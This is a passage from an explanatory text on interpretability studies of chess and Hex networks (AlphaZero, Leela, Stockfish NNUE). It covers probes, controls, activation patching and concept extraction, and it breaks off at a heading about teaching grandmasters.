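The researchers repeated this process for each concept, layer and checkpoint. With 209 concepts and 21 depths (the input and 20 layers), a full set for one checkpoint is 4,389 probes.

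### Scores and controls

The researchers scored the yes-or-no probes by the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50%, the result of guessing, counts as zero. For all other concepts they used the coefficient of determination,

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *g*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c* is the true value for a position, *g* is the probe's prediction, *c̄* is the average true value, and the sums run over the test positions. The denominator is the total squared error of someone who ignores the position and always predicts the average. So *r*² is the fraction of that error that the probe gets rid of.

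Suppose Stockfish scores four test positions −2, 0, 0 and 2, in pawns. The average is 0, so the denominator is 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. If the probe predicts −1, 0, 1 and 2, its errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0 in size, and their squares add up to 2. Then *r*² = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe would score 1, one that always predicted 0 would score 0, and a probe worse than that would score below 0. At 0.75, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is half the typical spread of the true values.

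A high score is impressive only if the probe could not have achieved it without the trained network. As one control, the study fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input. A linear model can read the difference in pawns from the input, because it is a count of one side's pawns minus a count of the other's. Check is harder because it depends on a combination, such as a rook on one square, a king on another and nothing in between. A linear model adds up separate contributions, so it cannot express such a combination. If a probe fails on the input but succeeds at layer 10, the layers in between have done part of the computation.

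The input already determines whether the king is in check, and no computation on it can add information about the current position. Those layers can only rearrange the information so that a simpler function can use it, and *r*² measures how much of it a linear function can recover.

Another control probed the network before training, when its weights were random. Even a random network mixes its inputs in thousands of ways, some of which may help a probe. The same control had weakened part of the evidence in the meta-learning study by Mikulik and colleagues, but the AlphaZero result was clearer. For many concepts, probes did badly on both the raw input and the untrained network, so McGrath and colleagues could attribute the later improvement to what AlphaZero had learned.

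The researchers also replaced a concept's values with random numbers and fitted probes to those. The scores were zero at every layer and checkpoint. This rules out some mistakes, such as test positions leaking into the training data, but it is a weak test because no probe can predict independent random numbers for new positions. Comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network are more informative.

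### When and where concepts appeared

The researchers plotted the results for each concept as a surface, with the layer on one axis, the number of training steps on another, and the probe's score as the height. They called these what-when-where plots because each one shows what concept the network represents, when in training it appears, and where in the network it becomes readable. The plots include both main controls, with the raw input as layer 0 and the untrained network as step 0.

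In many of the plots, the surface is low and flat for roughly the first 32,000 steps, about 3% of training. After that, scores climb steeply from layer to layer and level off, usually around layer 10. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, for example, the probes for Stockfish's total score reach an *r*² above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards once the network has trained for 64,000 steps.

That strong result is perhaps less surprising than it looks, because the total score estimates who is winning and AlphaZero is explicitly trained to predict who will win. Two good estimates of the same positions should usually agree, even if they are computed differently. Narrower concepts such as pins and mate threats are better evidence of shared ideas, because the network was not trained to report them.

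Other concepts took longer to develop. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a paper on another chess network, uses the bishop pair to illustrate the plots. The bishop pair is clearest very late in training, in the middle and later layers, which is surprising because anyone can check for it by glancing at the board. It may have come so late because keeping a fact readily available is of little use to the network until it plays chess well enough to use that fact.

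In a few plots the surface rises and then falls. As AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's score for threats first became easier to predict from its activations, then harder. Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. Stockfish's imbalance score, which adjusts the value of pieces according to which other pieces are on the board, could be predicted from early layers but not from the last one. It seems unlikely that AlphaZero had stopped tracking threats or material, since it was still improving. It may have developed its own way of assessing them that no longer matched Stockfish's, or it may have used the information in the earlier layers without passing it on in the same form.

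The probes could not predict some concepts well anywhere in the network, and these failures are hard to interpret. AlphaZero might not represent the concept at all, or it might represent it in a way that a linear model cannot read. It might also spread the concept thinly over thousands of activations, which would be hard for the probe to detect because the L1 penalty favours solutions that use only a few. Although a high score is good evidence that the information is present, a low score may only reflect the limits of this kind of probe.

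The levelling off after layer 10 can also be interpreted in more than one way. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network had finished computing these concepts by then, and that the remaining layers either chose a move or computed things not on their list. The 209 human concepts therefore did little to describe what half the network was doing. The researchers wrote that understanding these later layers would need new ways of discovering concepts, and they made a first attempt by breaking the activations down into recurring patterns without naming any concept beforehand.

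The researchers also published a complete set of plots for a second training run, which started from different random weights. But they did not release AlphaZero's code or weights, which they said was technically infeasible, so nobody outside could repeat the measurements on the same network. Some researchers instead used Leela Chess Zero, a freely available program that learns the same way as AlphaZero. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) describes applying the same type of probe to several Leela networks to replicate the results. Another group had been working at the same time on a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex, and *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) reports similar findings.

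### Signs of looking ahead

The score for mate threats keeps rising through the layers instead of leveling off in the middle of the network, which suggests that later layers are still computing whether a threat exists. Confirming a mate threat requires considering a move that the opponent has not made, and checking that the king would then have no escape and that no piece could block or capture the attacker. McGrath and colleagues took this as evidence that the network represents some consequences of the opponent's next move. In 2022 they wrote that one-step planning is "arguably" encoded.

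The researchers found another hint by studying the mistakes of the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network, where it was most accurate. They compared its predictions with the true scores on the test set and picked out the 0.05% of positions with the largest errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

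Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen, and White can recapture. By a simple piece count, White is a queen behind, which is worth about nine pawns, so Stockfish's formula gives a very low score. But once White recaptures, the two sides will be level. A prediction near zero is therefore a huge error when measured against Stockfish's formula, even though it describes the game much better.

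McGrath and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from how the two programs search. When Stockfish reaches a position in the middle of an exchange, it keeps searching until the exchange is over, so its formula is rarely applied to a half-finished one. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop just after Black's capture, and the network then has to evaluate that position. A network that ignored the recapture would give the search badly wrong values, so training should favour one that accounts for it.

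The explanation fits the 12 positions well and gives the errors a meaning in chess, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers presented their account as a hypothesis. A simpler possibility is that the network learned that a queen under attack is worth less than a safe one, and recognizes such a queen from the arrangement of the pieces, without representing any future move. The same doubt applies to mate threats, many of which follow familiar patterns that a player can spot without calculation.

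Jenner and colleagues (2024) later tested for look-ahead directly in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela's network without its search. They chose puzzles with one clearly best line of play that the network solved and a weaker network found difficult, so that simple patterns were less likely to be enough. They slightly altered each position, for example by adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. Some of the largest effects came from squares where a piece would land later in the winning line. A probe on the activations could also predict the player's move after the opponent's reply.

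This is much better evidence than 12 outliers because the researchers changed the activations and watched the output change, but it is only indirect evidence about AlphaZero. Leela learns by the same method, but the network Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, which can move information across the whole board in one layer. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The distance depends heavily on the position, and the network appears to process several lines of play at once.

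The network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. These puzzles also showed all the signs of look-ahead. In the last layers, the network's output shifted increasingly toward safe moves, and in 68.3% of the puzzles a quiet move replaced the winning one. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter this shift, the network returned to the correct move in 71.7% of cases.

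## What did AlphaZero's changing play add to the probes?

A network can encode information about king safety that has no effect on its play, so the probes alone could not show what AlphaZero's evaluations depended on. McGrath and colleagues therefore studied the network's evaluations, the opening moves it favoured, and games between versions from different stages of training. They also searched the activations for patterns without choosing concepts beforehand.

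### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluations

The researchers tried to predict the network's value *v*, its estimate of the game's result, from human concepts alone, with the model

*v̂* = tanh(*w*·*c* + *b*),

where *c* is a list of concept values and *w* holds a weight for each. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and AlphaZero's network uses it in the same way at its last step. A probe predicts a concept from the network, whereas this model predicts the network's output from concepts. The researchers fitted it separately at each checkpoint, on 100,000 positions.

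In the simplest version, *c* contained only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weight is 0.2 for a pawn and 1.8 for a queen, for example, a player who is a pawn ahead gets a value of tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, and one who is a queen ahead gets tanh(1.8), or about 0.95, which is close to a certain win. The ratio of these weights makes a queen worth nine pawns. Beginners learn that value for the queen, along with five for a rook and three for a bishop or knight. By 128,000 training steps, the values fitted to AlphaZero were close to these.

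This agreement is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it may seem. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and Kramnik had already fitted a similar model to the results of AlphaZero's games. The fitted values were 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. They also trained AlphaZero on altered versions of chess. When pawns could move sideways, a knight was worth only 1.8 pawns and a queen 5.92, because the pawns were much stronger. Piece values therefore depend largely on the rules, and any strong player would probably arrive at similar ones under the same rules.

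The second version of the model used six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation so that they could compare the weights. In the preprint, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety and mobility at about 32,000. The published version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* covers three training runs and adds confidence intervals, which show detectable effects earlier. The weights for material and space differed from zero at 2,000 steps, and those for king safety, threats and mobility only after 8,000. But these last three weights stayed small until about 32,000 steps, so the order matches the preprint's. Material's weight later fell somewhat as the weights of the subtler concepts rose.

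The probe scores for many concepts also began to climb at around 32,000 steps. The match is more specific for Stockfish's imbalance score, which probes could predict from the early layers but not from the last one. Its weight in the value model was small at 32,000 steps and soon fell back to about zero. Both results suggest that AlphaZero's evaluation makes little direct use of it.

This evidence usefully supports the probes because it concerns the network's output, but it is only partly independent of them. Both methods rely on the same Stockfish functions, so a poor definition of king safety would affect both. The weights also show only correlation. A side with a safer king and freer pieces is often winning for other reasons too, and when several scores rise together, the model can divide the weight among them in different ways. A larger weight for mobility therefore does not prove that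 AlphaZero computes mobility and then adds it to its evaluation.

### Opening moves and entropy

The researchers also compared AlphaZero's opening moves with five centuries of recorded human games to find out whether there is a natural order in which to discover chess. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, the chess journalist Peter Doggers quotes Tomašev as calling AlphaZero a "Petri dish" for this question, since researchers can retrain it many times but cannot restart human history.

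They measured the variety of first moves by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each move and the sum runs over all the moves. White has 20 legal first moves. An untrained network gives them roughly equal probabilities of 1/20, so the entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If White always played the same move, it would be zero. Raising 2 to the power *H* converts the entropy into an equivalent number of equally likely moves, a conversion that *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* uses to estimate how many moves a player seriously considers.

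After a million training steps, AlphaZero's first-move entropy had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, depending on the training run. The average, 2.86 bits, is equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In human games, the entropy rose over time. It was 0.33 bits in recorded games from 1400 to 1800, when White almost always moved the king's pawn two squares (1. e4). That is about the same as if one move were played 94% of the time and another 6%. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

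Different starting points explain much of why entropy rose in the human games and fell in AlphaZero's, so the contrast doesn't establish that people broaden their ideas while AlphaZero narrows its own. AlphaZero began at the highest possible entropy and could only fall, while the human figure started close to zero and had little room to fall. The samples also differ because, as McGrath and colleagues pointed out, the historical records mostly come from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its games as a beginner. The human figure also combines many people. If half the players always opened with the king's pawn and the other half with the queen's pawn, the entropy would be one bit even though no individual ever varied.

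The timing of the changes is more relevant to the probes. AlphaZero's first-move probabilities stayed almost uniform for about 25,000 training steps. Then the two most popular human moves, 1. e4 and 1. d4, quickly became more likely. Black's four classical replies to 1. e4 began with a combined probability of 20%, as expected from random choice, and reached 80% by about 60,000 steps. The researchers suggested that the network could recognize good openings once it had learned the value of the pieces and of moving them freely.

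That is plausible, and the opening probabilities come directly from the network, without any probe. But a rapidly improving program gets better in many ways at once, so the coincidence in timing cannot show that knowledge of mobility, for example, caused the change in openings.

### Different runs, different replies

The Ruy Lopez shows how much the choice of opening can depend on chance. Both sides advance the king's pawn two squares and develop a knight, and White then brings out a bishop to attack Black's knight. Black's two main replies are the Berlin Defence, which develops the other knight (3… ♘f6), and 3… a6, which challenges the bishop with the rook's pawn. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, but it became fashionable after Kramnik used it against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. Many now regard the two replies as equally good.

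The researchers trained AlphaZero four times with different seeds, the numbers that determine its random starting weights. After a million steps, the four networks gave Black's replies these probabilities:

| Training run | 3… ♘f6 (Berlin) | 3… a6 | 3… ♗c5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

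Two runs strongly favoured the Berlin and two strongly favoured the pawn move. If the replies are about equally good, one might expect a network to split its probability between them, but none did. Self-play may help explain this, because once a network favours one reply, it trains more on the resulting positions and less on those that follow the alternatives.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* had earlier reported that AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin, in line with the human view that it is solid. This result suggests that another seed might have led to the opposite preference. The same caution applies to any claim about AlphaZero's opening preferences based on one training run.

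Two networks can learn to evaluate material, mobility and king safety in much the same way and still choose different moves. Identifying a network's concepts with probes would therefore not be enough to predict its play.

### Kramnik's assessment

Kramnik studied games between four checkpoints from a single training run, saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. Each checkpoint played the next one, with 100 games planned for each pair. He wrote his assessment before seeing the study's other results.

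The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games. Kramnik thought that the weaker version evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the stronger one evaluated material well. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought these two differed mainly in king safety, with the weaker version underestimating its opponent's attacks, overestimating its own, and undervaluing long-term sacrifices.

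Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, Kramnik again saw the most progress in attack and defence. The stronger version was better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material. He saw less difference in positional play and endgames. The published score for this pair is 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to only 80 games.

An Elo gap can be estimated from a score with the formula

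gap = 400 log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)),

where *s* is the stronger player's share of the points and a draw counts as half. A score of 79 wins and 20 draws in 100 games makes *s* equal to 0.89 and the gap about 363 points. The 80 listed games of the last match give about 215. For the first match the formula gives no finite gap, because the stronger version won every game. AlphaZero was still improving quickly, but each doubling of the training brought a smaller gain.

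Kramnik's account agrees well with the value model: material comes first, and king safety becomes important after 32,000 steps. He had not seen those results, so they could not have influenced him. He could also use his own idea of king safety, whereas the probes relied on Stockfish's formula. This makes his assessment the best independent support for the order in which the concepts appeared. It is still the judgement of one expert, who was also a co-author, about one training run. Human beginners learn in roughly the same order, so he may have been inclined to look for it. Since he saw only games, his assessment cannot show which layers contain a concept.

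### Tactics before positional play

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. Tactics are short, forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate, while positional play is about lasting advantages such as better-placed pieces. The researchers tested his impression by generating games from two sets of openings. The tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, and the positional set included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. If tactical skill develops first, gains should be larger in the tactical set early in training and in the positional set later.

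The preprint compares win rates and Elo gaps between checkpoints in the two sets. McGrath and colleagues considered the results circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's view and said establishing the order would take more work. The test does not appear in the main text of the *PNAS* version.

An opening is only a rough guide to the skills a game will require. A Berlin game can be decided by a tactical mistake, and a Najdorf can end in a quiet endgame. Some main lines of the Berlin are also known for leading to draws, which reduce the measured gap even if the stronger player's advantage is otherwise similar. If the stronger player wins 60 games, draws 20 and loses 20 in a tactical opening, the Elo gap is 147. If it wins 30, draws 60 and loses 10 in a quieter opening, the gap is only 70, although it wins three games for every loss in both. A difference between the two sets could therefore reflect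 the openings as well as the order of learning. In any case, the test provides little support for the probes because it does not measure any of their concepts separately.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* tested play more directly, using the board game Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. It paired probes for nine concepts with separate tests of whether an AlphaZero agent could use them. One concept is the bridge, two pieces that can be connected through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player has to fill the other to connect the pieces. The researchers built 100 positions for each concept, and for concepts like the bridge they made sure the agent would lose if it missed the right reply.

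By the end of training, the agent could use all of these concepts to win. It did worse at avoiding dead cells, where a piece can never affect the result, and still filled them in about 25% of the tests. Its play usually began to improve before the probe scores did. The researchers' explanation was that the search found the useful moves first, and the network picked up the concepts later as it learned to imitate the search. They did not test whether failing to represent a concept in a particular position caused a mistake there. Even so, testing the agent's use of each concept separately connects probe results to play much more closely than general improvement in chess openings can.

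### Patterns without names

All the methods so far depended on a person to supply a concept or interpret a game. To find patterns in the activations without choosing concepts first, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization. The method approximates a layer's 256 numbers for each square with a small set of recurring patterns, called factors:

*Z* ≈ *AF*.

Each row of *Z* contains the activations for one square in one position. *F* contains the factors, and *A* records how much of each factor is present. No entry in *A* or *F* can be negative, so factors add together without cancelling out, which often makes them easier to interpret as parts of a whole. The researchers used 36 factors for each layer and drew the amounts in *A* as a heat map on the chessboard. A person could compare the maps for many positions and try to guess what a factor represented.

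Some factors seemed to show threats from the opponent's pieces, and others good candidate moves. Nobody had given the method a definition of a threat, so these factors provide evidence of human-like concepts without relying on Stockfish's formulas. But people chose the names after looking at the maps, and a plausible name may fit only the positions they examined. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. "There are loads of factors we don't understand yet," McGrath told ChessBase in 2021.

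The probes left a gap in the same place, as their scores mostly levelled off halfway through the network. The missing part may include chess ideas that people do not have. Kramnik suspected that AlphaZero used meaningful patterns that make little sense to humans, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later described a way to extract new concepts and teach them to grandmasters.

The preprint also includes a simpler analysis, of the covariance between activations and inputs. If *a* is an activation and *x* is 1 when a particular piece stands on a particular square and 0 otherwise, their covariance is the average of

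(*a* − *ā*)(*x* − *x̄*),

where *ā* and *x̄* are the averages over all positions. It is positive if the activation tends to be higher when the piece is there. Calculating it for all 64 squares produces a map. For an activation that detects knight attacks on a central square, for example, the map should highlight the eight squares a knight's move away.

This requires no concept definitions either, but it can mislead. After White castles on the kingside, the king and a rook usually stand next to each other, so an activation that responds only to the king will also covary with the rook. Covariance is also measured one piece at a time, so it can miss a combination such as a pin, which depends on three pieces in a line. It can help a researcher guess what a single activation responds to, but it is weak evidence for the more complex concepts the probes found.

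## Do the probes show that AlphaZero uses human concepts?

The probes showed that a simple model can predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. Prediction alone does not show that the network represents those concepts, since the activations may encode something that tends to accompany king safety, for example, and not king safety itself. It also does not show that the network uses the concepts, meaning that its moves or evaluations would change if its internal representation of them changed.

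In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that probing could measure only correlation between human concepts and the network's activations, not causation. They called the concepts represented only on the assumption that being able to predict them linearly from those activations is enough.

### Why prediction is not representation

One problem is confounding. Suppose AlphaZero has no internal marker for a mate threat but has one for an exposed king with an enemy queen nearby, and the two features agree in 95% of the test positions. A probe for mate threats that reads the exposed-king marker will then label 95% of positions correctly. On the study's scale, where guessing scores zero, that is 0.90, and most people would take that as a sign that the network represents mate threats. Testing on new positions doesn't help, because the two features agree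 there too. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that their held-out positions could show that a confounder was reliable but could not rule one out.

The researchers also had no threshold for *r*² above which a concept counts as present. A score can be below 1 even if the network has all the information. For example, one of AlphaZero's 256 maps of the board might mark the square of any queen that the opponent can capture. A sparse probe might keep only the weights for the squares where queens most often get captured, and miss the rest. The researchers put more trust in sharp rises between layers or checkpoints, because they had fitted all the probes for a concept in the same way, so a rise had to come from a change in the activations.

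Some concepts also include a judgement. Stockfish's threats score, for example, depends on both which threats exist and how bad each one is. Probes did much better on specific facts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, than on the overall threats score. This suggests that AlphaZero computes threats, even if its overall assessment of them differs from Stockfish's or is hard for a sparse probe to read.

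### The pinned queen

Testing whether AlphaZero uses a concept requires changing that concept while keeping everything else the same. This is hard in chess because concepts overlap so much that few can vary alone, which McGrath and colleagues illustrated with a pinned queen. Suppose Black's queen stands between Black's king and a white rook, and White can capture the queen. A researcher wants a version of this position in which White cannot capture the queen but nothing else differs. Moving the queen off the line puts Black in check, and removing the rook changes the material balance.

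McGrath and colleagues suggested an alternative, which they left to others to try: leave the position as it is and change the activations from which the probe reads the concept. This would test whether later layers use that part of the activations. But the changed activations may be unlike any that a real position produces. The network might then behave incoherently, so a different move would mean little.

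### Testing representation and use in Hex

Hex is simpler than chess, and researchers can build positions around a single pattern. For *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Charles Lovering, Jessica Forde and colleagues at Brown University studied an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a 9 × 9 board. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept. Half of the comparison consisted of boards on which they had scattered the pattern's pieces.

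The Hex study used a stricter control than the random numbers in the chess study. The researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and fitted a second probe to the network's activations on these scrambled boards. Scrambling keeps all the information but destroys its meaning in Hex, so they counted only the accuracy that the real probe gained over the scrambled one. Most concepts passed this test. The gain was small for two patterns called ladders, which the control probe also found easily, perhaps because they occur only along the edges and so have few possible arrangements.

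The best layer for finding a pattern depended on the situation. Probes for a bridge usually did best in the final layers if the bridge would decide the game immediately, and in the middle layers if it was useful but not yet decisive. The network may therefore not represent "bridge" in a single place.

The researchers also found, without fitting a probe, that the network had learned from play to represent the board's geometry. The network receives the board as a plain list of cells, with no indication of which ones touch. When the researchers compared the first-layer weights for different cells, the cells with the most similar weights were almost exactly those that touch on the board.

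The separate tests of play, in which the agent had to find a forced reply or lose, add evidence that it uses the concepts. But the researchers pointed out that an agent could pass all the tests that required a winning reply by following one general rule, to interrupt any enemy chain that is about to win, without distinguishing a bridge from the other patterns. The agent's results differed somewhat between patterns, which counts against this explanation but doesn't exclude it.

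### Stockfish's own network

Stockfish later added a neural network too, which immediately made the program about 80 Elo points stronger. For a while, users could choose between the network and the handwritten formula. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used this option to compare the two evaluations. They probed the network for human concepts and fitted a linear model to predict each evaluation from a list of concepts, much as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero's value.

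To estimate how much each concept contributes, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a concept's contribution over all combinations of the others. Suppose mobility alone explains 30% of the variation in an evaluation, king safety alone explains 20%, and together they explain 40%. Mobility adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 25. King safety adds 20 or 10, so its share is 15. Shapley values divide credit fairly between overlapping concepts, but they still only describe correlations.

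The study's most relevant finding is that Stockfish's network can detect certain threats from the position alone, without searching ahead. Probes of AlphaZero had suggested something similar in positions where White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's network is shallow and quite different from AlphaZero's, so this ability is probably not specific to one design. The study adds to the evidence that human concepts can be predicted from a network, but it doesn't show which of them the network relies on.

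### Changing Leela's activations

The look-ahead experiments on Leela Chess Zero provide much better evidence of use. In an example from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 before it plays the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Because the network had produced the replacements itself, they were less likely to cause the incoherent behaviour that McGrath and colleagues had worried about.

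The researchers measured the effect in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the landing squares of the player's two moves. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

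They also found attention heads whose patterns match the way pieces move. Of the network's 360 heads, 22 followed knight moves, 27 bishop moves and 29 rook moves. In the example, the rook heads should help the network work out what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, the researchers blocked the information leaving the future square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is good evidence that Leela uses a very basic human concept, how each piece moves, to assess future positions.

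Another head, in layer 12, often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting a single number in its attention pattern to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

A probe also predicted the player's second move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. This result is convincing because changing the activations for the same squares affects the choice of move. The probe's accuracy alone would be open to the same doubts as the AlphaZero probes.

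Cruz found that probes could recover information about the opponent's replies, but replacing the activations for the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on the network's choice. The network may use this information indirectly, in a way the method misses, or it may hardly use it. The probe results alone would give a researcher no reason to treat the opponent's moves differently from the player's own.

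Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. A network damaged at random would be more likely to play an arbitrary move, so this is a good sign that the disrupted squares held information about that line.

These results cover only some positions, since Jenner and colleagues kept only 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles. In 83% of those they kept, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. They could not say how common look-ahead is in ordinary positions, and they did not work out the full algorithm.

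### King safety, threats and the final move

Knowing how pieces move is a simple concept. Sandmann and colleagues tested more complex ones, including king safety and threats, again using Stockfish's formulas. Instead of fitting probes, they calculated how a network's choice of moves would change a concept on average:

Δ*c* = Σ *π*(*m*) [*c*(*s′*) − *c*(*s*)],

where *π*(*m*) is the probability of move *m*, *s* is the current position, *s′* is the position after the move, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose the network gives 80% to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and 20% to one that worsens it by 0.3. Then Δ*c* is 0.16 − 0.06, or 0.10. By this measure, Leela's early and middle layers favoured attack, before the late shift toward safe moves described earlier.

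They then calculated which direction in the activations most influenced Δ*c* and pushed the activations along it. The best setting made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than random directions did. The network solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This intervention, on a concept from the list McGrath and colleagues used, shows that the balance between attack and safety affects Leela's play. It doesn't show that Leela stores anything like Stockfish's threats score. The researchers chose the direction for its effect on the moves, so pushing along it was bound to change them in the expected way. The informative result is the improvement in puzzles, though directions for some other concepts also produced improvements, but smaller ones.

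In some puzzles, Leela found the right move but then played another, which makes it harder to say what it means for a network to use a concept. In 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela's value output gave the position after the correct move a better chance of winning than the position after the move it played. One part of a network's output can therefore depend on information that another part overrides. The earlier finding that king safety and mobility help predict AlphaZero's value is evidence about its evaluations, and may not apply to its moves.

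Researchers have also found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which the parts of the network responsible for planning affect its behavior. Like the Leela work, these studies show that interventions can establish that a network uses what it represents, but they concern planning rather than the strategic concepts on the AlphaZero list.

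### Concepts that nobody has written down

Another objection to the AlphaZero study is that its method may not work outside chess. Doctors who want to know what a diagnostic network has learned have no program like Stockfish to label thousands of examples automatically.

One reply is that the matrix factorization described earlier needs no labels. In AlphaZero, one factor in the first layer showed where a player's pieces could move diagonally, up to three squares away, and longer moves appeared in later layers. A factor in the third layer seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Nobody had written a function for that count, but once someone has recognized it, they can write one and test it. McGrath and colleagues considered such an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative check, preferably one that changes the input.

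This gives researchers a way to start without a chess engine, but it still relies on a person to recognize the pattern. Lisa Schut and colleagues, including McGrath, tried to avoid that step in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint that appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. They looked for concepts that human players might not have, and tested whether people could learn these unnamed concepts from examples.

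### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The aim was to find ideas that the program learns only when it is already very strong. In each position AlphaZero's search produced a favoured line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that it corresponded to a direction *v* in the activations. They looked for the *v* that minimizes

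|*v*|₁ subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the favoured line and an inferior one, and |*v*|₁ is the same L1 penalty as in the probes. (A vector of zeros satisfies this trivially, so a solver also needs some way to exclude it.) The condition means that the concept must be at least as strong at every step of the favoured line. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

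The researchers tested the method on concepts they had labels for. On new examples, the inequality held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. About ten examples were often enough for the piece concepts. This is encouraging for fields without an engine, because an expert who cannot write a formula for a concept may still be able to supply ten examples of it.

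Most of the directions found in this way were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher's top move in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the teacher's move probabilities on some of those positions, then tested it on others. To separate learning the concept from general improvement, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

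The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They then compared how many independent directions the activations contained. The inputs were almost equally varied, with 728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human ones. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games had 8,269 and the human games 7,857. For each concept they calculated

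novelty = error(human, *k*) − error(AlphaZero, *k*),

where each error measures how badly *k* basic directions from one set of games reconstruct the concept's direction. They kept a concept only if the result was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

A concept counts as "novel" here if it fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games. An idea that strong players know well but seldom get a chance to play could therefore pass this test too. The test is useful for choosing candidates, but only people can judge whether an idea is new to them.

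### Teaching four grandmasters

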